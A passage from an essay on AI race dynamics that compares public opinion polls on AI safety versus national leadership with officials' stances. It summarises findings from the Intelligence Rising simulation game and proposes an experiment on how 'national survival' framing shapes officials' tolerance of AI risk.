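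| The same question about weapons | Other nations develop them first | 53% in favour, 32% opposed |

Leading in AI is popular when a survey question mentions no tradeoff, but most people would give up some of that lead when the question sets it against safety. The safety questions make this choice easy because they leave out what would happen to the country if it lost the lead. Respondents have to imagine R, the earlier model's term for the harm from losing to the rival, and many may picture only slightly worse chatbots. The question about weapons suggests a much larger R, because in it a rival has built machines that could kill Americans.

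The thought of facing a rival with weapons their own side lacks seems to change people's answers. The military setting alone doesn't explain the difference, because Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred safety in warfare too when the question mentioned no rival.

That is roughly what a securitizing move about AI tries to achieve. An official who persuades people that general progress in AI is itself a weapon in Chinese hands has turned a question about rules into one about defence. None of these polls tested this, but a poll could do so by asking the Change Research question twice, once as written and once with a sentence claiming that the country with the best AI will win the next war.

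The survey results also differ for people who saw AI as risky. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, these people preferred safety more strongly, whereas in Jungherr and colleagues' data they were slightly more favourable to military AI. Both results can be true, because someone who considers AI powerful and dangerous may want the army to have it but use it under strict rules.

### The public and officials

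Official policy puts less weight on safety than the public does. Hegseth told Pentagon staff that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, but only 9% of Gallup's respondents would trade safety rules for the fastest development. The comparison is rough, because Hegseth was writing about military AI and Gallup asked about AI in general. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared each government's approach with public preferences, and found the American approach the furthest from what people want, including Americans.

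Such a gap can be reasonable. Officials see secret intelligence, and they will take the blame if the country loses a war, whereas someone answering a poll can choose safety without giving anything up. But officials can also be wrong in ways the public is not, for instance because they spend all day with people whose job is to look for threats from China.

Polls provide very little evidence of what officials privately think. The closest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who found that elites preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other people did and were more supportive of government control. They defined elites as people with high education, high incomes, and managerial or professional jobs. Many senior officials would fit that definition, but so would many dentists and accountants, so the result is only weak evidence about the people who approve weapons or waive tests.

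The public is also poorly informed about the race. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although the China commission had judged in 2024 that the United States led in AI models and computing power. The error dates back to at least 2018, when respondents to GovAI's survey rated Chinese AI research slightly above American research. Yet most Americans are not impatient with safety rules, even though prospect theory suggests that believing they are losing can make people take more risks.

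Polls of voters are also a weak guide to policy, because leaders can act without convincing most people, as Blair did over Iraq. McGillen describes how Donald Trump told 40 million television viewers in 2019 that migrants were causing a security crisis at the Mexican border. In a poll that year, 51% agreed that there was an escalating security crisis and 49% thought politicians had manufactured it. Voters split almost as evenly over his proposed barrier, with 49% in favour, but Trump still declared a national emergency.

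### Intelligence Rising

Unlike questionnaires, simulation games let researchers watch people make a series of decisions under pressure. The best-documented game about AI is Intelligence Rising, in which players compete to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes lessons from 30 events that used an earlier version.

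In the standard game, two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team decides how to divide its AI research and picks up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their own choices secret afterwards. A facilitator then announces what happened, using scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and it is possible for all four to lose.

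The games usually turned into a race. Players running companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority inside the firm. Players stole model weights or research secrets in all or nearly all of the games. The teams tended to split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of such an attack to deter a bid for dominance, but in the games the threat often failed and players carried it out.

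Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. Players found this hard and usually managed it only when a government took control of its companies or partnered with them. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the Chinese side was generally "more consistent and rational" than the American side in trying to reduce risk, partly because American elections kept disrupting policy. If real Chinese leaders behaved this way, Americans who assume that China will always put speed ahead of safety would be overestimating the danger of slowing down.

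But this is evidence about how players imagine China. Of the 35 games held at least partly in person, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none were in China. The facilitators also noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and British students are unlikely to be better at playing members of China's Politburo. The rules may also make China look more consistent, since its team faces no elections.

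The players, who were also not officials, came mostly from universities, training courses, think tanks, student groups and AI companies. The facilitators found them largely by word of mouth. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge or training in the field.

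Some of the racing was just following the rules, because the game is designed as a race and tells the teams how to win. Losing a gamble in the game also causes no deaths, and a player who wants an exciting afternoon may gamble more than a minister would. The players' knowledge of AI risk arguably still makes the racing more worrying, since officials who know less might do the same.

The evidence comes from three facilitators who helped design the game, decided what happened in it, and wrote about the results. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory and on reports for clients. They acknowledge most of these limits and say that the game is mainly for teaching. It is useful for identifying problems a race might cause, such as theft of model weights or a last-minute attack, but not for estimating how often they would occur. The facilitators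 also never ran the same game with and without talk of national survival.

### The missing experiment on officials

No published study seems to have measured how much risk of an AI catastrophe officials would accept, or whether describing AI as a struggle for survival changes this. Exercises with serving officials might provide some evidence, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that much of what is known about wargames stays inside the military universities and think tanks that run them.

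In a simple experiment, researchers could give officials the same facts about a new AI system, a rival's progress and a safety test that would take two months. Half would read only the facts, in plain language, and the other half would also read that the nation's survival was at stake. Each official would then say whether to wait for the test, and how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they would refuse to deploy the system without it.

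Finding enough officials would be the hard part. If the frame had the typical effect of a frightening message, 0.29 standard deviations, researchers would need about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and few can get nearly 400 senior officials to fill in a questionnaire. Retired officials and congressional staff would be easier to recruit, and their answers would still be much more informative than those of students.
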